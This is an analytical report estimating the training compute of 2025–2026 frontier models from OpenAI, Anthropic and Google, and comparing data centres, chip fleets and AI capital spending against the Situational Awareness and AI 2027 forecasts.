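OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than its predecessor (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

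The short gap and the lower price suggest that OpenAI kept Astra's base model, trained it further and made it cheaper to run. If so, the later model would not count as a second large run, and its training compute would be Astra's plus an unknown amount of post-training. The price is only weak evidence, because GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 and $50, a small fraction of GPT-4.5's price, although it almost certainly took more compute to train.

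## Anthropic and Google: runs known only from indirect evidence

OpenAI gave a chip count for GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders have nothing comparable for Anthropic's latest Claude models or Google DeepMind's latest Gemini models. Nvidia's sales are a poor guide to either company's training runs because both train largely on other chips. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. Estimates of the compute used to train their 2026 models depend on assumptions about power, prices and model sizes, and could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

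### Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4

The mid-2025 list of large models from Epoch AI includes five from Anthropic.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6e25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6e25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores, plus a remark on cost |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4e25 | Low-precision | Remarks on cost |
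| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0e25 | Speculative | Possible scale-up from 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | Speculative | Larger than the Sonnet models |

The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best supported, because the cost gives a second way to estimate it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". Vladimir Nesov, who had checked the chip timing in *AI 2027*, converted this into FLOP. At the low end, $40 million at $4 an hour buys 10 million H100-hours, or 1.1e25 FLOP at 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. At the high end, $80 million at $2 an hour buys 40 million hours, or 1.4e26 FLOP at 50% utilisation in 8-bit. Nesov settled on 4e25, close to Epoch's estimate from benchmark scores. This agreement supports the figure, although the cost alone allows a range of more than tenfold.

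Amodei added that no larger or more expensive model was involved in the training. Unlike GPT-5, this model therefore raises no question of whether to count the compute of another model that wrote its training data.

Anthropic described the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in almost the same words, which Epoch AI used to estimate its training compute at 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. The model came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Anthropic seems to have improved its main model over that period without using much more training compute.

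There is no cost figure for Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI reasoned that the model was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost certainly took more compute, and could be comparable in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. This gave a likely range of 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP. The listed figure of 1.5e26 is towards the top of that range, and Anthropic has published nothing that would rule out half that amount.

### Nesov's 1.3e27 for the Mythos models

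Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 and later released Mythos 5. Leaked material described Mythos Preview as the first of a new tier, larger than Opus. Nesov initially considered 1e27 FLOP a reasonable rough estimate for it. He later calculated 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and named Mythos 5 as the probable example.

He started from electric power. Each leading AI company had 1 to 2 GW of computing capacity in late 2025, and he assumed that 300 MW of it went to the largest pretraining run. That is enough for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which have nearly the same total speed:

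300,000 chips × 1.3e15 FLOP per second in 8-bit ≈ 4e20 FLOP per second

4e20 × 40% utilisation × 3 months (7.9e6 seconds) ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

None of these inputs is evidence about Mythos itself, because Nesov would get the same answer for any company with that much power. He thought GPT-5.5 might have used as much. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the total.

| Assumption | Nesov's value | Alternative | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
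|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the run | 300 MW | 150 MW | 6e26 |
| | | 600 MW | 2.5e27 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit | 6e26 |
| Chips | H100 or Trainium 2 | Blackwell | 1.9e27 |
| Length | 3 months | 2 months | 8e26 |
| | | 4 months | 1.7e27 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 9e26 |
| | | 50% | 1.6e27 |

The power figure is the most doubtful. Nesov inferred that Anthropic had about 1 GW at the end of 2025 from a forecast for the end of 2026 and a growth rate of about threefold a year. The 300 MW would then be nearly a third of Anthropic's total. That much was physically available, since Anthropic uses Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where seven buildings have about 65 MW each. But Anthropic also needed power to serve customers and run experiments.

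The number format matters just as much. Nesov assumed 8-bit training because Nvidia designed Rubin to do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, compared with twice as fast on earlier chips. This suggests that Nvidia expects its customers to train in 8-bit. The design is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because Anthropic does much of its training on other companies' chips and trained Mythos before Rubin was available.

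The run comes to 3e26 FLOP assuming half the power and 16-bit arithmetic, or 2.5e27 FLOP assuming twice the power and 8-bit arithmetic. The estimates therefore span nearly an order of magnitude, and the lowest is only twice Epoch's figure for Claude Opus 4.

All these figures cover pretraining only, and reinforcement learning could add half as much again.

### Model size, chip memory and speed

Nesov also worked out how large a model should be to make good use of 1.3e27 FLOP, and whether a company could afford to run it for customers.

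For a given amount of compute, there is a best balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads. Nesov took Meta's results for Llama 3, which suggest about 40 tokens per parameter for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model that uses one parameter in eight, which he calls 8x sparsity, he tripled this to 120 tokens per active parameter. The standard rule then gives the size:

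6 × active parameters × (120 × active parameters) = 1.3e27

The solution is about 1.3 trillion active parameters and 160 trillion training tokens. At 8x sparsity, the model has about 10 trillion parameters in total.

A model of that size is hard to serve because the chips have to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as they generate text. Nesov set a target of 80 tokens per second for each user. He assumed that drafting several tokens at once, a common shortcut, triples the speed, which leaves 37.5 milliseconds for each pass through the model. He also assumed that half the memory holds parameters and the other half holds a working record of users' conversations.

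A rack of Nvidia GB200s has 14 terabytes of memory and takes 24 milliseconds to read all of it. If a model is split across two racks, reading the parameters takes 12 milliseconds in each rack and reading the conversation records takes another 12, for a total of 36. A third rack would bring the total to 48, which is too slow. Two racks have room for about 27 trillion parameters in 4-bit form, so a model with 10 trillion fits easily. The newer GB300 has more memory but takes longer to read it, so a model can use only one rack without being too slow, and the limit is 20 trillion parameters.

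A rack of Trainium 2 chips, which Anthropic also uses, has only 6 terabytes of memory, too little for a model of this size. Nesov thought Anthropic had probably designed Mythos for Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, whose chips are connected in groups with at least 50 terabytes of memory.

Sparsity is the most disputed assumption here. Critics pointed out that open Chinese models use a much smaller share of their parameters for each token, about one in thirty for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Nesov replied that Chinese developers choose high sparsity because they lack the compute to train models with more active parameters. He would expect a model with one in thirty parameters active to need 240 training tokens per active parameter. The same 1.3e27 FLOP would then suit a model with about 0.95 trillion active parameters and 29 trillion in total, which is slightly too large for the Nvidia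 racks.

An error in sparsity or serving speed would change Nesov's description of the model much more than his compute figure, which comes from power and time. Even if Anthropic could serve only 6 trillion parameters, it could use 1.3e27 FLOP at 8x sparsity by training on about 290 trillion tokens. Nesov assumed that at most 200 trillion different tokens exist, so training would have to repeat some of them. At some point the extra training wouldn't be worth the money, and a company in that position might choose a smaller run. The serving calculation therefore shows that a run of 1.3e27 FLOP would have made commercial sense, but not that Anthropic did one.

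### What the price of Mythos 5 implies

Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, twice its price for Claude Opus 4.6. The cost of processing an input token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, so price is a possible clue to a model's size, and therefore to its training compute.

Nesov assumed that Mythos 5 took at most four times as much pretraining compute as Claude Opus 4. The best number of active parameters grows with the square root of compute, so Mythos 5 would have at most twice as many as Opus 4 and cost at most twice as much to run. If Anthropic keeps about 70% of the price of Opus 4.6 as gross margin, it would keep at least that share of the price of Mythos 5.

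The assumption doesn't fit Epoch's estimate. If Mythos 5 took 1.3e27 FLOP and Opus 4 took 1.5e26, a ratio of nearly nine, then Mythos 5 would have about three times as many active parameters as Opus 4. The margin would fall to about 56%, which is still healthy. If the doubled price instead reflects a doubling of active parameters, and Opus 4.6 has a base model like that of Opus 4, then Mythos 5 took about 6e26 FLOP. The price is compatible with both compute estimates.

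Guesses about the size of the Opus models give some support to Epoch's figure of 1.5e26 FLOP. Nesov thought Opus 4 might have 3 trillion total parameters, and Elon Musk put Opus at about 5 trillion. Assuming 8x sparsity and 120 training tokens per active parameter, those sizes imply 1.0e26 and 2.8e26 FLOP, on either side of Epoch's figure. Musk runs a competitor and may also have been guessing.

### How Nesov's figure compares with Epoch's

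Epoch AI has no estimate that could be used to check the figure of 1.3e27 FLOP for a Claude model. Its detailed list ends in mid-2025, and Grok 4 was still its largest known run in the second half of 2026. Epoch extrapolated that about 30 models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, so a few near 1e27 would be unsurprising.

A better test is to apply Nesov's method to the previous generation, for which Epoch has figures. For 2025 models, he assumed 100,000 H100s and calculated 6e26 FLOP, and he thought GPT-4.5 was probably of that scale. Epoch later estimated 2.1e26 for GPT-4.5 and 4.6e26 for Grok 3, which xAI trained on 100,000 H100s. Nesov's estimate is therefore 1.3 to 3 times Epoch's figures. If he overestimated the 2026 models by the same factor, Mythos 5 took between 4.6e26 and 1.0e27 FLOP.

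Most of that gap comes from the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, his 100,000 H100s would have performed 3.1e26 FLOP, between Epoch's two figures. If developers had switched to 8-bit by the time Anthropic trained Mythos, his higher figure could be right for 2026 even though it was too high for 2025.

Growth at Epoch's rate of 5x per year from Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025, gives a similar estimate of 7.5e26 FLOP after one year. Mythos 5's pretraining compute therefore seems most likely to be between 5e26 and 1.3e27 FLOP, with Nesov's estimate at the top of that range.

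Mythos Preview's performance can't narrow down how much compute its training used. A chart in Anthropic's system card for the model shows a gain of about 8 points over Opus 4.6 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 was about 12 points. A much larger pretraining run would explain such a jump in a single release, but so would better post-training.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic says they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they represent at most one new run. If Anthropic built them on the base model of Mythos 5, their training compute is that of Mythos 5 plus further post-training. If Anthropic trained a new base model, the total could be considerably higher. There is no good public evidence about which it did.

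### Gemini 1.0 Ultra and training across several sites

The best estimate is for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's first large Gemini model. Epoch AI combined benchmark scores with what was known about the hardware to estimate its training compute at 5.0e25 FLOP, more than twice the figure for GPT-4.

The hardware calculation alone gave 6e25 FLOP, but Epoch's code used a run length of one to six months, while its notes gave three to six. With the range in the notes, the result rises to 1e26. SemiAnalysis had reported that Google used two groups of seven pods, each with 4,096 fourth-generation TPUs, or about 57,000 chips in total. At 40% utilisation and a peak of 2.75e14 FLOP per second per chip, they would perform 6.6e25 FLOP in four months. The true figure is probably between 5e25 and 1e26.

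Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra in several data centres at once. This is difficult because all the chips adjust the same parameters and have to combine their results after every step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the sites would have to exchange about 1.6 terabytes after each step. Each step took Meta about six seconds when it trained that model. To finish the exchange in one second, the sites would need a link of about 13 terabits per second, and if the chips waited for the exchange to finish, they would be idle about a seventh of the time.

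The size of Colossus ruled out the highest estimates for Grok 4, but the size of Google's largest data centre doesn't set an upper limit on its largest run, because Google can link several clusters to train one model. When Google released Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, it also announced clusters of 100,000 sixth-generation TPUs. One cluster would perform about 2.9e26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, and three working together would perform about 8.6e26. Outsiders don't know how many clusters Google linked for any particular model.

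### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro

Epoch AI estimated 1.6e25 FLOP for Gemini 1.5 Pro from its benchmark scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it says only that training probably took more than 1e25 FLOP, a very low minimum for a 2025 model. Its reasons are that Google had plenty of hardware and presumably built the model on a base at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so its scores don't help estimate its training compute, because they also depend on how much it reasons before answering. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, on an index of ten evaluations, but Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra used 27,000. A curve that converts scores into training compute would assign both models the same amount despite that difference. With a lower limit on its reasoning,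 Argon would probably have scored worse, and the curve would have given a lower estimate for the same model.

The available figures for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, are outsiders' guesses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more essential information than earlier cards. But The Memo's *Special edition* (2025), a newsletter analysis, still described all the details needed for a size estimate as confidential. It guessed from prices, similar models and the supply of TPUs that Google had trained the model on about 100 trillion tokens. With Nesov's ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter, that implies 0.83 trillion active parameters and 5.0e26 FLOP.

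Nesov himself guessed that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were both sized for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1e26 to 5.3e26 FLOP. He thought reinforcement learning might have used a similar amount again. The two guesses are compatible, but both start from the typical hardware and models of that period, so they are hardly independent.

Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, credited the improvement over Gemini 2.5 to better pretraining and post-training. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the pretraining could have improved without more compute.

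### Google DeepMind's statement on Gemini 4 Argon

Google began giving selected users access to Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief, Kavukcuoglu (2026), announced its general release on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses the reasons for the model's performance in a section on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its first finding there is that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration".

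Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score on the company's internal capability index to more compute and organisational investment. On its own, the score might have looked like a sign of acceleration.

The statement is good evidence that Argon received more compute than Google's usual rate of growth would have provided, but it doesn't establish how much more. Google could have used the extra compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning or preliminary experiments, and only the first two count as training compute. Google also didn't separate the effect of compute from that of organisational investment, which could cover anything from hiring to moving staff from other projects.

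Google DeepMind also had some reason to prefer this explanation, because the alternative was that AI had begun to accelerate its own development, a danger the report was meant to assess. But Kavukcuoglu later called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent progress, in an interview on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts can be partly true. AI was writing more than 75% of the company's production code, while people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But the interview makes it harder to treat compute as the main cause.

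Scores from Artificial Analysis also suggest that Argon's own training run played a limited role in its improvement. Argon scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class, but Gemini 3.8 Flash had already scored 11 points higher than that model. Unless Google trained Gemini 3.8 Flash with the help of a much larger model, nearly half the improvement came from something other than Argon's scale.

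The size of Google's enormous fleet is little help in estimating the run, because the Gemini team has to share the fleet. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* described a desperate fight over compute between the team and Google Cloud, and concluded that Google Cloud had won. If so, part of the increase for Argon may have been a recovery from an unusually small allocation.

Price is even less useful for estimating Google's training compute than it was for Anthropic's. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists $2 per million input tokens, a 50% launch discount from the standard price of $4. Mythos 5 cost $10. If price were proportional to active parameters across companies, and Mythos 5 took 1.3e27 FLOP to train, Argon would have taken only 2.1e26, less than half of Epoch's figure for Grok 3. It is much more likely that Google, which designs its own chips, has lower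 costs or accepts a smaller margin.

A rough hardware calculation gives a more sensible figure for Argon, plausibly anywhere from about 5e26 to 3e27 FLOP. If Google trained it on 100,000 Ironwood chips (about eleven of its largest pods) for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would have used 1.4e27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or half that in 16-bit. Twice as many chips, spread over two sites, would have doubled the total. The range is wide because the number of chips is purely illustrative. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and if they share a base model, the range covers one large run rather than four.

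## Data centres and chip fleets against the projected build-out

Hardware is much easier to check than training runs. Satellites can photograph a gigawatt data centre's cooling equipment, local governments publish its permits, and a publicly listed owner has to describe it in securities filings. On this evidence, the largest data centre has grown almost exactly as fast as Aschenbrenner projected. OpenAI's chip fleet has been slightly smaller than the one Dean assumed for his leading company, but the world's stock of AI chips is probably ahead of Dean's forecast. Capital spending is ahead of both forecasts.

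### Colossus 2 and the projected 2026 cluster

*Situational Awareness* projects that the largest training cluster in about 2026 will have 1 million H100e, draw 1 GW and cost tens of billions of dollars. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis reached that size in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), it has 1.11 million H100e, 946 MW of IT power (power for the computing hardware, without cooling) and a capital cost of $35.8 billion.

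The company began clearing land at the end of February 2025. It had a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200s running by October 2025, a second of 110,000 GB300s by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more GB300s by mid-June, less than 16 months after clearing began. The chip counts come from SpaceX's prospectus, and Epoch AI dated each stage from satellite images. To check the last stage, Epoch AI estimated that the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW.

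In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard of AI trends gave a higher figure for Colossus 2, 1.5 million H100e. The lower figure of 1.11 million is more credible, because it matches 440,000 chips at about 2.5 H100e each, and 1.5 million H100e of the same chips would need nearly 1.3 GW. The lower figure also fits a November report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that puts Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2. Horinger has 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, which is 7% of 1.11 million but 5% of 1.5 million. The dashboard may have counted both Colossus sites, which together had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026.

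Either figure meets Aschenbrenner's projection for computing power. The match on electricity is less close than it appears. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a default ratio of total power to IT power of 1.4 for sites outside the big cloud companies, which would put Colossus 2's total power at about 1.3 GW. Epoch AI also expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

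### Earlier and future record holders

Colossus 2 is the latest in a quick succession of record holders for computing power. The table, based on Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres, shows which developers used each site at the time.

| Date | Site | H100e | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | Google DeepMind |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | xAI |
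| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | xAI |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 | Meta |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | Meta |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.11 million | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |

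Epoch AI calculated that the computing capacity of the largest AI cluster had doubled every seven months. That is 3.3x a year, or 0.52 orders of magnitude, compared with the half an order of magnitude that Aschenbrenner assumed. The size also matches his projection of a cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents in about 2024. The exact growth rate depends on the end date. It is 3.9x a year from the start of Colossus 1 to June 2026, but 3.0x if measured to early November, when Colossus 2 was still the largest.

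Power has grown more slowly than computing power. The highest IT power at any single site doubled every ten months, or grew 2.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. Computing power per watt at the largest sites therefore improved by roughly 1.4x a year, while Aschenbrenner assumed no improvement. Power has also become a poor guide to which site has the most computing power. By November 2026, New Carlisle had the most power, at 1,037 MW, but only 818,000 H100 equivalents, because Amazon filled it with the less efficient Trainium 2.

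An extension of Colossus 2 will probably set the next record. Epoch AI expects a third building to bring the site to 1.82 million H100e, 1.5 GW and $58 billion in the first quarter of 2027. In mid-2026, it projected that Google's Goodnight site would reach 2.0 million H100e in October 2027 and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to reach 3.5 million between those dates, but in October 2026 Epoch AI cut its projection for the finished site from 3.67 million to 2.25 million.

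If Meta finishes Hyperion on time, the largest site will still be on Aschenbrenner's path, which reaches about 3.2 million H100e at the end of 2027. The cluster he projects for about 2028, with 10 million H100e and 10 GW, looks too large for any single site by then. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028. Even with as much computing power per watt as Hyperion, it would have about 5 million H100e. Epoch lists planned sites only after construction has begun, so a developer could still start a larger one. But gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so the developer would have to start very soon or build as fast as xAI did.

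The dates are also uncertain. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2 in 2026. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach 820,000 H100e on 21 June, but the increase appears in its change log only on 19 October. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene went from 764,000 to 1.02 million H100e on 1 November, the projected date. Epoch AI generates the log automatically, so the Abilene entry may be a projection whose date had arrived, not an increase an analyst saw in a photograph.

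### The five largest developers' fleets

A developer's fleet includes every chip it uses for research, training and serving customers, whether it owns or rents them. Epoch AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates the fleets of five companies at the end of 2025. The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), except for OpenAI's, which is from the announcement.

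| Developer | December 2024 (H100e) | December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0x |
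| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0x |

The SpaceXAI estimate is the best grounded, because nearly all its chips were at the two Colossus sites and SpaceX has disclosed how many chips are there. OpenAI's is also good. The company disclosed power capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the power into chips using the mix that Nvidia sold in each period. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $16.3 billion in 2025, and got 1.64 million H100e. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when power gives 384,000 H100e and spending gives 506,000.

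The other figures rest on weaker evidence. Anthropic's starts from a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on computing in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the memo unless Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year or paid much less for them. But Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e in Trainium chips alone, so a total of more than a million is plausible.

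It is hard to estimate how much of Google's and Meta's chip fleets their AI labs get. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of those chips were installed and running, and that DeepMind had 46% of the running chips (range 32 to 67%). It describes parts of this estimate as guesswork. DeepMind's fleet could therefore have been larger than OpenAI's, or only a little more than half its size.

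### OpenAI against OpenBrain

Dean modelled the leading company in *AI 2027* on OpenAI, so OpenAI's fleet is the natural comparison. Epoch AI estimates that it grew from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. Dean gave averages over a period, so the last column of the table converts the year-end estimates into averages, assuming steady growth between them and growth of 4x a year for the first two months of 2026.

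| Period | Dean's leading company (H100e) | OpenAI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 2024 | 250,000 | ~210,000 |
| End of 2024 | 460,000 | 386,000 |
| Average for 2025 | 1 million | ~900,000 |
| Agent-1's training, July 2025 – February 2026 | 1.6 million | ~1.4 million |

OpenAI's fleet was 10 to 16% below the forecast throughout, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. At the rate the fleet was growing, a 15% shortfall put it about six weeks behind the forecast.

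In AI 2027's story, OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100e and 2 GW of power by late 2025. OpenAI had nearly as much power, at 1.9 GW, but only about 70% of the computing capacity. Its fleet provided about 920,000 H100e per gigawatt, compared with 1.25 million for OpenBrain, partly because many of OpenAI's chips were still from the H100's generation.

The five leading developers' share of the world's chips has so far stayed close to Dean's forecast, rising from about 22% at the end of 2024 to 31% at the end of 2025. Dean put the share at 21% at the end of 2024 and 65% at the end of 2027, and growth at a steady rate between those figures would have reached 31% by the end of 2025. The actual shares are estimated by dividing the companies' combined fleets by cumulative chip sales. The medians in the table of fleets add up to 1.5 million H100e for 2024 and 6.1 million for 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier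 labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. The five companies had a larger share of the chips already running, at 38 to 51%.

### Spending and rentals in 2026

No comparable fleet estimates exist for the end of 2026, but planned spending suggests continued rapid growth. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill. Dean's two tables put the leading company's spending at $30 billion or $40 billion. Some outside forecasts gave OpenAI 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year, which Epoch AI thought implied roughly another fourfold increase in H100e. Growth of 3x to 4x would take the fleet to between 5.2 and 7.0 million H100e. The average over the year would be 3.2 to 3.8 million, again slightly below the 4 million Dean assumed.

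Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, from a smaller base. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarises a finding of 18 November 2026 that spending is rising about 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

However, spending can grow faster than the number of chips, and in 2026 it probably did at Anthropic. Epoch AI noted in May that hourly GPU rental prices had already risen about 30% that year. The same month, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. The deal accounts for well over a third of Anthropic's third-quarter spending.

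SpaceX has similar deals with Google and the start-up Reflection AI. Google is renting 110,000 GPUs, presumably about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October 2026, and Reflection AI pays $150 million a month. Google's price comes to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long contracts for Nvidia chips in August 2025. If Anthropic pays the same rate as Google, its monthly $1.25 billion covers about 380,000 H100e, including some 100,000 at Colossus 2. It may well get more compute, because Colossus 1 is older and should be cheaper.

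Those rates allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's fleet in the third quarter. Apart from the SpaceX deal, Anthropic was spending about $25 billion a year. That pays for 1.4 million H100e at $2.00 an hour, or 2.5 million at $1.15, roughly what it seems to have paid at the start of 2026. The Colossus chips bring the total to between 1.8 and 2.9 million. The fleet would then have grown by a factor of 1.5 to 2.4 in nine months, which is fast but could be well short of 4x a year.

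The rentals have had a larger effect on SpaceXAI. Its parent company owns the data centre with the most computing power in the world, but the lab may have barely more computing power than it had a year ago. If the Google and Reflection chips are at Colossus 2 and all the tenants pay the same rate, they together use about 430,000 of the site's 1.11 million H100e. That leaves around 700,000 for SpaceXAI and Cursor, the coding company that SpaceX acquired in 2026. SpaceXAI alone had an estimated 615,000 at the end of 2025.

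### The world's stock of chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts the chips that manufacturers have delivered worldwide, including any not yet switched on. It estimates five designers' sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, then adds them up. Most of its estimates have a 90% interval of about 1.5x in either direction.

Epoch AI estimates that 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, slightly above Dean's forecast of 18 million. Sales are the fairer comparison because Dean forecast chips produced, not chips running. Only 12 to 16 million of the H100e sold were running, because companies need three to six months to install new chips.

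The 2026 figures in the table are extrapolations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year, and the same growth from 20 million H100e would give 52 million. Extrapolating from sales gives a similar total. If capacity tripled to 20 million in 2025, companies bought about 13 million H100e that year. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown 2.5x a year since 2024, so 2026 sales would be about 33 million, bringing the total to 53 million.

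| Date | Dean's forecast (H100e) | Sold | Installed and running |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million | ~7 million | – |
| End of 2025 | 18 million | ~20 million | 12–16 million |
| End of 2026 | 40 million | ~52 million (extrapolated) | 32–42 million (extrapolated) |

On these figures, the stock of chips started slightly below Dean's forecast, passed it during 2025 and will end 2026 about 30% above it. Dean's expected growth rate of 2.25x a year was too low. Even allowing for the delay in installing chips, the number running would be close to the 40 million he forecast.

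Aschenbrenner's projection of yearly shipments is vaguer and easier to meet. He expected tens of millions of H100e in about 2026, and 33 million is within that range. His projection of 5 to 10 million for 2024 was a little high, because Epoch AI's growth rates imply about 5 million.

Growth in AI chip sales has slowed since the first rush in 2023, when quarterly sales rose about 6x. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may reflect a pause between chip generations, since the data ended in July, before Nvidia had recorded any sales of Rubin. Shipments of Google's chips did not pause. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That was twice the second-quarter total and a tenth of all the AI computing power sold up to the end of 2025.

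### Capital spending

Spending is further ahead of the forecasts than chips are. Aschenbrenner projected about $500 billion of AI investment for 2026 and Dean $600 billion, and both projected about $1 trillion for 2027. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, would spend nearly $700 billion that year. By June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) was projecting $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. The hyperscalers spent $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, within 1% of Epoch AI's February prediction.

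These totals differ slightly from what Aschenbrenner and Dean forecast, because they include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out companies such as SpaceX. Epoch AI estimated that total AI capital spending would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. If so, the industry has reached the level forecast for 2027 up to a year early.

Some of the money also goes towards leases and power contracts for future sites, according to Axios, which can't be used to train models yet. Even so, spending per new chip is roughly what Dean expected. His 2026 forecast works out at $24,000 per H100e produced, and $770 billion for 33 million H100e is about $23,000 each. The extra chips therefore seem to have come mainly from extra spending rather than unexpectedly cheap hardware.

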